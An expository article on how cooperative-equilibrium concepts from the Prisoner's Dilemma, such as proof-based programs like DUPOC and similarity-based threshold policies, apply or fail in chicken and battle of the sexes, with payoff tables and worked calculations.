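# Cooperative equilibria in games without a cooperate-or-defect choice: chicken and battle of the sexes

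## The games, their payoffs and what a cooperative equilibrium is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, that no party has a reason to change on its own. A cooperative equilibrium is, loosely, one that is also good for the parties as a group. Most work on cooperative equilibria starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players either cooperates or defects, but many games don't offer that choice. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. In battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both games have good outcomes, but the players may have to do different things, draw lots or take turns to reach them, in which case no single action can be called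 "cooperate".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the basic terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. Both serve a moderate sentence if they both confess and a short one if they both stay silent. Staying silent is called "cooperate" and confessing is called "defect".

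A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Each player has four possible payoffs: R (reward) if both players cooperate, T (temptation) if only the other player cooperates, S (sucker) if only they cooperate, and P (punishment) if neither does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The table gives the row player's payoffs in a version from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). The game is symmetric, so the column player's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

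| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who follow this reasoning earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

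A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. A strategy may be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning the player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. With mixed strategies, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, because players compare average payoffs.

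Two further tests separate good outcomes from bad ones. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection fails this test. The other three outcomes pass, including the two in which a defector gets 4 and a cooperator gets 0. The minimax payoff is the most a player can secure when the other tries to hold that player's payoff down. In the table it is 1, because the other player defects and the best reply is to defect too. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least the minimax payoff, which rules out the two outcomes with payoffs of 4 and 0. Only mutual cooperation passes both tests. The label fits the Prisoner's Dilemma well because both players reach this outcome by the same action, which is called "cooperate".

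The prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to games in general, because most games can't be solved by strict dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry calls it atypical, since each action either strictly dominates or is strictly dominated, and so the game has a single solution.

### Chicken and battle of the sexes

Exchanging S and P in the table above turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of chicken. The worst outcome is now a crash, which happens when neither driver swerves, so a driver who expects the other to go straight does better to swerve. Below, *concede* means swerve and *insist* means go straight. R is the payoff when both drivers concede, and P is the payoff when both insist. Chicken A has (R, T, S, P) = (3, 4, 1, 0). Chicken B has (3, 7, 1, 0), with a larger T, the payoff for insisting when the other driver concedes.

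In chicken, each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, so neither action dominates. Each version therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver concedes and the other insists. Each also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers concede with a probability q that makes the average payoffs from conceding and insisting equal, so neither can gain by changing. In Chicken A, conceding earns 3q + (1 − q) on average and insisting earns 4q, so q = 1/2 and each driver averages 2. In Chicken B, the prize for insisting when the other driver concedes is larger, and q is only 1/5. Both drivers therefore insist four times in five, crash in 64 per cent of encounters and average only 1.4.

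Battle of the sexes goes back to 1957, when Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described it as a choice between a prize fight and a ballet. Textbooks often use two concerts instead, one of Bach and one of Stravinsky. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. If they attend the same concert, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they attend different concerts, both get 0.

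| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Described this way, the players must do the same thing, which looks like the opposite of chicken. The appearance comes from the names. Call it insisting to go to one's own favourite and conceding to go to the other's. Player 1 insists by choosing Bach, while player 2 insists by choosing Stravinsky, and the table becomes:

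| | Player 2 concedes | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 concedes | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now the players meet only if one concedes and the other insists, as in the equilibria of chicken. In the common notation the game is (0, 2, 1, 0). It still differs from chicken in R, the payoff when both players concede. Two drivers who both swerve do fairly well, whereas two concert-goers who both give way sit in different halls, each listening to the composer they like less.

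Whether a game is symmetric can depend on what its actions are called, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* calls a game player-symmetric when both players have the same actions and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Battle of the sexes doesn't meet this definition when the actions are the concerts, because two people at the Bach concert get 2 and 1, and swapping their identical choices leaves those payoffs unchanged. Renaming the actions "concede" and "insist" makes the game player-symmetric.

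| | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (R, T, S, P) | (3, 4, 1, 0) | (3, 7, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) |
| Pure equilibria: payoffs of the one who insists and the one who concedes | 4 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Probability of conceding in the mixed equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Payoff to each in the mixed equilibrium | 2 | 1.4 | 2/3 |
| Minimax payoff | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
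| Payoff to each if both concede | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average to each from a fair coin flip between the pure equilibria | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

In chicken the minimax payoff is 1, because the harshest thing the other driver can do is insist, and the best reply is to swerve. In battle of the sexes, a player who knows where the other is going can go there too and get at least 1. The other therefore does the most damage by randomising, conceding with probability 1/3, which makes either concert worth an expected 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium the players meet only four times in nine, and each gets an expected 2/3, the same as they could secure against a hostile partner.

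The last two rows matter most for what counts as cooperation. In Chicken A, both drivers do better by swerving (3) than by letting a coin decide who swerves (2.5). In Chicken B, they do better with the coin (4) than by both swerving (3). The games differ in whether R is at least half of T + S, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma names after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod. Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, make a similar division. In their "weak" chicken, two cooperators together earn as much as a cooperator and a defector (4 + 4 against 1 + 7), and in their "strong" chicken they earn less (4 + 4 against 1 + 10). They say that they use the names "cooperate" and "defect" only for ease of description and that any others would do. Stark (2010) complains that research on cooperation mostly leaves out games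 in which unlike actions give the largest total.

Mutual concession in Chicken B is Pareto-optimal among the four pure outcomes, since each of the other three leaves at least one driver with less than 3. It is no longer Pareto-optimal if the drivers can randomise, because both do better on average when a coin they can both see decides who concedes. Even if they can only randomise privately, each averages 3.2 when both independently concede four times in five.

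Mutual cooperation is the only pure outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that is both Pareto-optimal and individually rational, but in chicken and battle of the sexes several outcomes meet both conditions. In Chicken A, every pure outcome except the crash does. In battle of the sexes, both ways of meeting do, while mutual concession meets neither condition.

### Three meanings of "cooperative equilibrium"

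Writers use the phrase in three senses, and a claim that is true in one can be false in another.

In its plainest sense, a cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with a good outcome. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has none. The repeated game has many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory notes, but not all of them are even-handed. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* mentions one in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 70 per cent of the time. In Chicken A, mutual concession does not qualify in this sense, because either driver would gain by going straight and taking 4. The pure equilibria do qualify if Pareto-optimality is enough. Anyone who thinks cooperation also requires a fair division will doubt that payoffs of 4 and 1 qualify, and will doubt it more for 7 and 1.

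Other authors use the term for an equilibrium of a larger game built around the original one, the base game. In the larger game, players might submit programs that read each other's code before acting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* uses a weaker setup, in which each player submits a policy with a threshold. The policy cooperates if a noisy measure of the difference between the two policies is no greater than its threshold. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. With the payoffs in the first table, both players submitting a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium, and both then always cooperate.

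Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap of 0.1 makes her own policy defect with probability 0.2, which gains her 0.2 on average, since defecting always earns 1 more. But it also makes the other player's policy defect with probability 0.1. Each defection by the other player lowers her payoff by 3, so she loses 0.3 on average and ends up worse off by 0.1. Mutual cooperation has become stable, although the payoffs of the base game have not changed.

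Enlarging the game in this way can make many outcomes stable, perhaps too many. The same paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, the policies can play any individually rational pair of strategies in equilibrium. In the proof, each policy plays its part of the desired pair when the measure reports a match, and otherwise holds the other player to the minimax payoff. Meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky can both be stable in this way. Mutual concession in battle of the sexes cannot, because it gives each player 0, which is less than the minimax payoff of 2/3. Whoever designs the measure has to choose among the remaining outcomes.

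In its third sense, "cooperative equilibrium" is a new solution concept meant to replace Nash equilibrium as the account of how people will or should play. Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, start from the observation that people often cooperate when it is not a best reply. For each player, they compute the highest payoff the player could get with any strategy if the other player gave a best reply to it. A pair of strategies that gives both players at least this much is a perfect cooperative equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's best reply is always to defect, so the highest such payoff is 1, and mutual cooperation gives both players more than that. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the concept reduces to individual rationality.

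In chicken and battle of the sexes, the bar is too high for both players to meet. In Chicken A, a driver who insists gets 4 if the opponent gives the best reply. Both players would therefore need 4, but no outcome pays them more than 6 in total. Rong and Halpern find the same problem in a version of battle of the sexes in which the players favour different meeting places. They lower (or raise) both bars by the same amount, to the highest level that some pair of strategies can reach. In Chicken A, this selects mutual concession. In Chicken B, each driver concedes with probability 4/5, and in battle of the sexes the two pure equilibria tie.

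Halving all of player 2's payoffs breaks the tie. It does not change player 2's preferences, but the rule then selects the Bach concert, player 1's favourite. Lowering both bars equally makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same for both players, which the payoff table does not show. Defining the Prisoner's Dilemma requires no such comparison, because the definition uses only each player's own ranking of the outcomes. Rong and Halpern also define a looser concept, called simply cooperative equilibrium, in which a player can deter a deviation by punishing it. Both pure equilibria of battle of the sexes are cooperative equilibria in this sense, so the concept does not single one out.

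At least two more proposals use the name "cooperative equilibrium". *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013) derives an equal split of a sum of money if the two players perceive money in the same way. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) compares what players can expect acting alone with what they can expect as a coalition, and calls a game Pareto solvable if one of these arrangements is best for both players.

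In chicken and battle of the sexes, it matters which of these cooperative equilibria can be defined from the payoffs alone. Such a definition uses only the payoff table, and renaming the actions or swapping the players does not change its result. Nash equilibrium, Pareto-optimality and the minimax payoff are all defined this way. A definition of this kind cannot select one pure equilibrium of battle of the sexes over the other, because swapping the players turns each into the other. It must include both, exclude both, or select something that treats the players alike, such as a lottery. A more specific definition needs something besides the table: a name for one of the actions, a coin that both players can see, access to the other player's program, further rounds, or a common scale for the two players' payoffs.

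## How rules built on a cooperate label work, and where they fail

A *labelled construction* is a rule for reaching cooperation that takes as given which action is "cooperate" (C) and which is "defect" (D). Two such constructions make mutual cooperation stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. In the other, a policy cooperates if the other policy is similar enough to it. Neither rule uses the payoffs, so both work unchanged in chicken and battle of the sexes once someone decides which action to call C.

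### Cooperating on proof

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then picks an action in the base game. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that this approach is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

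Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", a program that responds to what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. It searches every string of up to k characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, which is its *fallback action*.

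If the other program always cooperates, there is a short proof that it does, so DUPOC cooperates as long as k is large enough to allow that proof. The proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so it cannot prove that a defecting program cooperates. DUPOC therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, including one that always defects.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other once k is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95 per cent expected both proof searches to run out and both copies to defect.

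The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. For any statement p, if a proof system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless. Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

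For DUPOC, p is the statement that the two copies cooperate. The conditional follows from the code, since each copy cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem then implies that p is provable. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but DUPOC searches only proofs of up to k characters, so Critch proved a bounded version. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows fast enough, which in the setting of Critch and colleagues means faster than the logarithm of k. For DUPOC, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than that.

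The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate." A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose that the programs can verify Ψ. They can then also verify that they can verify it. Putting this together with Ψ gives them a proof that they will both cooperate.
3. DUPOC cooperates when it has such a proof. So if the programs can verify Ψ, they cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so Ψ is true.
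4. The first three steps amount to a proof of Ψ. The programs can therefore verify Ψ, and it follows that they cooperate.

Neither copy ever has to act before it has a proof. The search limit k only has to be large enough for the whole argument to fit.

Two copies of DUPOC are also a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who faces DUPOC can never get T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, because DUPOC cooperates only with programs that cooperate. That leaves R, S and P, of which R is the largest. The same reasoning applies to any player-symmetric game in which R is at least as large as both S and P.

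Critch proves that any two programs in a wide class he calls G-fair cooperate if their search limits are large enough, even if they are not copies of each other. Roughly, a program is G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and its limit on proof length grows with the length of the other's code. Critch and colleagues add CIMCIC, "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", which only has to prove that conditional. CIMCIC never cooperates with a defector either, and for large k it cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC.

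They also define CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with C and D exchanged. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

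### DUPOC in chicken

In chicken, it is natural to call conceding C and insisting D. The Löb argument does not involve payoffs, so two copies of DUPOC both swerve and each player gets 3. This is a program equilibrium in both Chicken A and Chicken B, because R = 3 is more than S = 1 and P = 0. DUPOC therefore stabilises an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the base game, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

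DUPOC does badly in chicken against a program that always insists. It finds no proof that the other driver will concede, so it insists as well, and both drivers crash and get 0. Conceding would have paid 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to a defector, and DUPOC avoids the worst payoff in the table by never cooperating with one. In chicken, conceding alone gives only the second-worst payoff, and DUPOC gets the worst by refusing to concede to a program that always insists. A player who submits DUPOC in the Prisoner's Dilemma is guaranteed at least the minimax payoff of 1. The minimax payoff in chicken is also 1, but a player who submits DUPOC there may get 0.

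If the program conceded as its fallback, it would avoid the crash but would concede to everyone. A driver who insisted against it would get 4 in Chicken A and 7 in Chicken B, instead of 3, so mutual concession would no longer be stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both deters the other player and protects one's own payoff. No fallback action does both in chicken, because insisting deters while conceding protects.

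How much this matters depends on how likely a player is to meet a stubborn program. A player can gain by submitting one, because "always insist" and "always concede" together form a program equilibrium in which the insisting player gets T. But if that player has misjudged the opponent and meets DUPOC, both crash.

The related programs CIMCIC and CUPOD do no better. CIMCIC cannot concede to a program that always insists, because it would first have to prove that if it concedes, the other program does too, which would be false. CUPOD insists when it has proved that the other driver will insist, which is when swerving is better. When two copies of CUPOD with a large search limit play each other, both insist and the cars crash.

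In Chicken B, DUPOC also cannot bring about the coin flip that gives each driver 4 on average, because it looks for a proof that the other program will take one particular action. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q.

With q = 0.8, two copies of this program that randomise independently reach the average of 3.2 mentioned earlier for Chicken B. The pair is a program equilibrium because a driver does worse by conceding either less or more often. A driver who concedes less often than 0.8 meets an opponent who always insists, and gets at most 1. A driver who concedes more often still faces an opponent who concedes with probability 0.8, against whom insisting yields 5.6 and conceding only 2.6. The probabilistic program improves on the plain label, but somebody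 has to calculate 0.8 from the payoffs first, and 3.2 is still less than 4.

### DUPOC in battle of the sexes

If C again means conceding, two copies of DUPOC with a large search limit k prove that they will both concede in battle of the sexes, so the players miss each other and get 0. If k is too small for any proof, both copies insist and the players still get 0, so changing k doesn't help. Any two G-fair programs with large enough search limits also both concede and get 0, even if they aren't copies of each other.

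In battle of the sexes, two copies of DUPOC are not a program equilibrium, since S = 1 is more than R = 0. A player can profit only by conceding without DUPOC finding a proof of it. Critch and colleagues see DUPOC's rewarding of programs whose cooperation is easy to verify as one of its attractions. In this game, however, a program that provably concedes to DUPOC gets 0, less than the 1 a program gets by conceding in a way too complicated to prove.

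The alternative is to let C stand for one concert, say Bach, and D for the other, Stravinsky. Two copies of DUPOC with large search limits then both go to Bach. But the players could equally call Stravinsky C, and player 2, who prefers Stravinsky, has a reason to. A DUPOC for Stravinsky goes to Bach unless it finds a proof that the other player will go to Stravinsky. Under the first labelling, it cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, so it is CUPOD. If player 1 submits DUPOC for Bach and player 2 submits DUPOC for Stravinsky, the result depends on how DUPOC and CUPOD behave against each other.

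Critch and colleagues left this as an open problem. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it from the apparent symmetry between the two programs, because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for a specific proof system, in which swapping C and D turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length.

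When DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC will defect. Exchanging C and D turns each of these statements into the other, so if both programs have the same search limit k, either both find a proof or neither does. They cannot both find one, because DUPOC would then cooperate even though CUPOD had proved that it would defect. Both searches therefore fail, and the programs fall back on their default actions, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every value of k.

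The theorem holds for any payoffs. Here it means that player 1's program outputs Stravinsky and player 2's outputs Bach. Each player submitted a program meant to bring about their own favourite evening, but ends up alone at the other's favourite. If each player instead submits the program for the other's favourite, each ends up alone at their own. The table gives the payoffs for all four combinations when the search limits are large and equal.

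| | Player 2: DUPOC for Bach | Player 2: DUPOC for Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: DUPOC for Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: DUPOC for Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

These are the payoffs of the original game. The players now have to agree on a label instead of a concert, which is no easier.

Even an agreement on the label would not be stable. Suppose both players agree to submit DUPOC for Bach, but player 2 instead submits a program that always goes to Stravinsky. Player 1's program finds no proof that player 2 will go to Bach, so it falls back on Stravinsky and meets player 2 there. Player 2 gets 2 instead of 1. The fallback action punishes deviation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it gives player 2 their favorite outcome.

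The theorem leads to a better outcome if C means conceding. When one player submits DUPOC and the other submits CUPOD, the first insists, the second concedes, and they meet. This is a program equilibrium, because the player with DUPOC gets 2, the highest payoff in the game, and the player with CUPOD gets 1, the most anyone can get against DUPOC. But the players would still have to settle who submits which program, and both would rather submit DUPOC.

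Adding more labels doesn't remove the difficulty. Critch and colleagues sketch a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They imagine a program that aims for mutual cooperation, settles for mutual defection if it cannot prove that, and encroaches if it can prove neither. They list how to build it as another open problem. The players do the same thing in both outcomes the program aims for, and a ranking of actions from best to worst cannot describe an outcome in which one player concedes and the other insists.

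### Cooperating with similar policies

The other construction that relies on a cooperate label, the threshold policy from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, requires far less access to the other player. It plays C only if the gap between the two players' thresholds, plus random noise, is no greater than its own threshold. The paper calls the game in which the players choose policies a *diff meta game*.

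The paper's first proposition describes all the equilibria of this kind. It concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either cooperates, which gives the other player G, or defects, which gives themselves 1 (G = 3 in the table used earlier). The noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and some maximum. If G is at least 2, a pair of thresholds is an equilibrium exactly when both are 0 or less, in which case both players always defect, or when they are equal and lie between 0 and the maximum noise. If both thresholds equal the maximum, the players always cooperate.

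The figure of 2 comes from the trade-off in the earlier example. When a player lowers her threshold, her probability of defecting rises by twice as much as the other player's, because her threshold falls while the measured difference rises. She gains 1 for each of her extra defections and loses G for each of the other player's, so the change doesn't benefit her if G is at least 2. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, because the measured difference rises by the same amount, so she cooperates as often as before while the other player cooperates less.

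The shape of the noise matters but its amount doesn't, because the players can scale their thresholds to match the amount. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, no equilibrium has both players always cooperating.

To use the same policies in chicken, someone has to label conceding as C. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this by hand in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* when they tested how language models respond to similarity scores. If both thresholds are 1 and the noise lies between 0 and 1, both drivers always concede. If one driver then lowers their threshold by a small Δ, that driver insists with probability 2Δ and the other with probability Δ. The driver who lowered the threshold gains T − R by insisting while the other concedes, and loses R − S by conceding while the other insists. Mutual concession therefore survives small deviations only if 2(T − R) ≤ R −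 S.

In Chicken A, both sides of this inequality equal 2, so the condition only just holds. Larger deviations lower the deviating driver's average payoff because they add a risk of a crash. That payoff is 3 − 4Δ² up to Δ = 1/2 and falls further beyond that. In Chicken B, the left side is 8 and the right side is 2, so mutual concession is unstable. A driver who lowers the threshold to 0.7 insists 60 per cent of the time and averages 3.9 instead of 3, while the other driver insists 30 per cent of the time and averages 2.1.

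In Chicken B, the drivers are still in equilibrium at any lower common threshold from 0 to 0.6. At 0.6, each concedes with probability 0.6 and averages 3, which is no more than they would get from always conceding. In battle of the sexes, with conceding as C, both players get 0 if both thresholds are 1, and either would gain by lowering theirs. The highest stable common threshold is 4/9, at which each player averages about 0.74.

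The next table compares the games. The last row gives the average payoff when a fair coin decides who plays C and who plays D.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, two copies of DUPOC with large k | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DUPOC against a program that always plays D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible reply to that program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
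| Each player, best equilibrium with a common threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Each player, fair coin | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Threshold policies also create a bad equilibrium in chicken. If both thresholds are 0, both drivers always insist and get 0. In the base game, either driver would gain by swerving. Under threshold policies, a driver who raises their threshold raises the measured difference by the same amount, so no increase makes that driver concede. The crash is stable unless the players can also submit a policy that concedes regardless of the measurement.

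### Why similarity does not settle who concedes

Other ways of measuring difference can support other outcomes, since the folk theorem for these games covers every individually rational pair of strategies. A uniqueness theorem in the same paper narrows these outcomes down when the measure meets three conditions. It must treat the players and their policies symmetrically. It must not rate any policy as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy is. And it must let a player appear as different as possible whatever strategy they go on to play. If the game also meets the theorem's requirements, any equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another gives both players the same payoff.

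A suitable game is player-symmetric, and each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on their own action and another that depends only on the other player's action. In a game with two actions, this means that R + P = T + S. The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets this condition, since 3 + 1 = 4 + 0. The other games don't: R + P and T + S are 3 and 5 in Chicken A, 3 and 8 in Chicken B, and 0 and 3 in battle of the sexes.

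The theorem does not apply to chicken or battle of the sexes, whatever numbers are chosen for the payoffs. If payoffs add up in this way, insisting changes a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. But in these games, insisting raises a player's payoff if the other player concedes and lowers it if the other player insists.

The condition matters in one step of the proof, where a player who gets less than the other by cooperating more submits a copy of the other's policy instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can equalize the payoffs and leave the player who was behind better off. In chicken, a driver who always concedes gets 1 while the other gets 4, but copying the other's policy of always insisting would cause a crash.

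The paper gives an example in which players can end up with unequal payoffs. Two players who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma also play a game of chicken, so each can defect, cooperate and dare, or cooperate and swerve. The measure counts two policies as similar if neither would defect against a similar policy. In one equilibrium, player 1 dares and gets 3 while player 2 swerves and gets 1. In another, the roles and payoffs are reversed. Similarity leads the players to cooperate but does not determine which of them swerves. Even the cooperation depends on a label, because the measure has to identify one action as defection.

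The training method in the same paper comes closer to doing without labels. It trains a neural network to maximise the sum of its payoff against a copy of itself and its payoff against a randomly generated policy. The method is named "cooperate against copies and defect against random" (CCDR), after its intended result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the objective contains only payoffs, and the method is defined for every symmetric game.

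The experiments used a complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the actions are mathematical functions, so a network must learn how to cooperate as well as when. After pretraining, two networks took turns adapting to each other. The 26 runs without pretraining generally ended in mutual defection, while 26 of the 28 runs with pretraining ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff with pretraining was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

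The first half of the training goal has a clear solution in the simple games, and nobody has to say in advance which action is cooperative. A policy that faces its own copy does best to always concede in Chicken A (payoff 3), to concede four times in five in Chicken B (3.2), and to concede half the time in battle of the sexes (0.75). But copies that see the same measurement and draw their random numbers separately can't arrange for one to concede and the other to insist, so the payoffs in Chicken B and battle of the sexes stay well below the 4 and 1.5 that a shared coin would give.

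These solutions may also be unstable. The method does not train networks to form an equilibrium. In the experiments, the networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but partly unlearned cooperation when they adapted to each other. Among the threshold policies above, conceding four times in five in Chicken B is unstable because the highest stable threshold is 0.6.

The second half of the training goal is riskier in chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If random policies concede half the time, the best reply to them in Chicken B is to insist, which yields an average payoff of 3.5, compared with 2 for conceding. A network trained this way would learn to insist against unfamiliar policies. If two such networks were trained separately and differed enough to be unfamiliar to each other, both would insist and crash. The paper acknowledges more generally that the best response to a random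 opponent often does poorly against a rational one.

Applying CCDR also requires defining what it means for the other player to use a copy of one's policy. In chicken the meaning is obvious, because both drivers can swerve or go straight. In battle of the sexes, a copy of "go to Bach" could mean that the other player also goes to Bach or that they go to their own favourite concert. CCDR needs the second reading, so someone must first match player 1's Bach with player 2's Stravinsky.

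## Deriving a cooperate label from the payoffs

To use DUPOC or a threshold policy, someone has to specify which action counts as cooperating, unless the payoffs already determine it. Researchers have proposed several definitions based only on the payoffs. All of them label swerving as cooperation in Chicken A, but they give different labels in Chicken B, and none gives a useful label in battle of the sexes.

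### The social-dilemma inequalities

A social dilemma is a situation in which people who each pursue their own interest leave the whole group worse off. For games with two players and two actions, the usual definition is a set of inequalities from work by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache in 2002. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give them as follows:

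- R > P: players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: players prefer mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: players prefer mutual cooperation to an equal chance of being the only defector or the only cooperator.
- T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"): players have some reason to defect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players may defect out of either greed or fear. In chicken only greed applies, because S is greater than P.

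The inequalities can also determine which action to label C. Swapping the names of the actions swaps R with P and T with S, so R > P holds for at most one of the two namings. In Chicken A, each driver prefers both swerving (3) to both going straight (0), so swerving has to be C. The remaining conditions also hold, since 3 > 1, 6 > 5 and 4 > 3. Leibo and colleagues use these payoffs as their example of chicken.

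Chicken B fails the third condition, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 8. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) finds that when P is 0 and S is 1, the condition requires T − R, the extra payoff from insisting against a driver who concedes, to be less than R − 1. When R is 3, the limit is 2. The extra payoff is 1 in Chicken A and 4 in Chicken B.

Authors explain this condition in different ways. Leibo and colleagues compare mutual cooperation with a lottery over T and S. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, compare it with alternating between the two roles, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) presents the inequality as a preference of the group. In a symmetric game the arithmetic is the same, but each explanation suggests a different alternative to both drivers swerving in Chicken B: tossing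 a coin, taking turns, or accepting an unequal outcome with a larger total. The condition only excludes games in which the players do best by acting differently from each other, and it doesn't determine which of these options is cooperation.

Battle of the sexes fails three of the four conditions. If conceding is C, then R and P are both 0, R is less than S, and 2R is less than T + S. The same three conditions fail if insisting is C, because both players get 0 whether they both concede or both insist.

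Labeling the actions by concert again doesn't yield a cooperate label either. The game is then no longer symmetric, but the inequalities can still be checked because Demir and colleagues state them separately for each player. If C is Bach, only one condition fails: player 2 prefers Stravinsky together ("mutual defection") to Bach together ("mutual cooperation"). If C is Stravinsky, the same condition fails for player 1.

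A small change to the payoffs would break the tie between R and P, but this would not help, because the label would then depend on which way of missing each other is less bad, even though the players want to meet. Suppose that players who miss each other get a little pleasure from hearing the music they prefer. Both insisting is then slightly better than both conceding, so the condition R > P makes insisting the cooperative action. If being alone at one's favourite concert were slightly worse instead, conceding would be the cooperative action. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) traces the names of these two games, Hero and Leader, to Anatol Rapoport.

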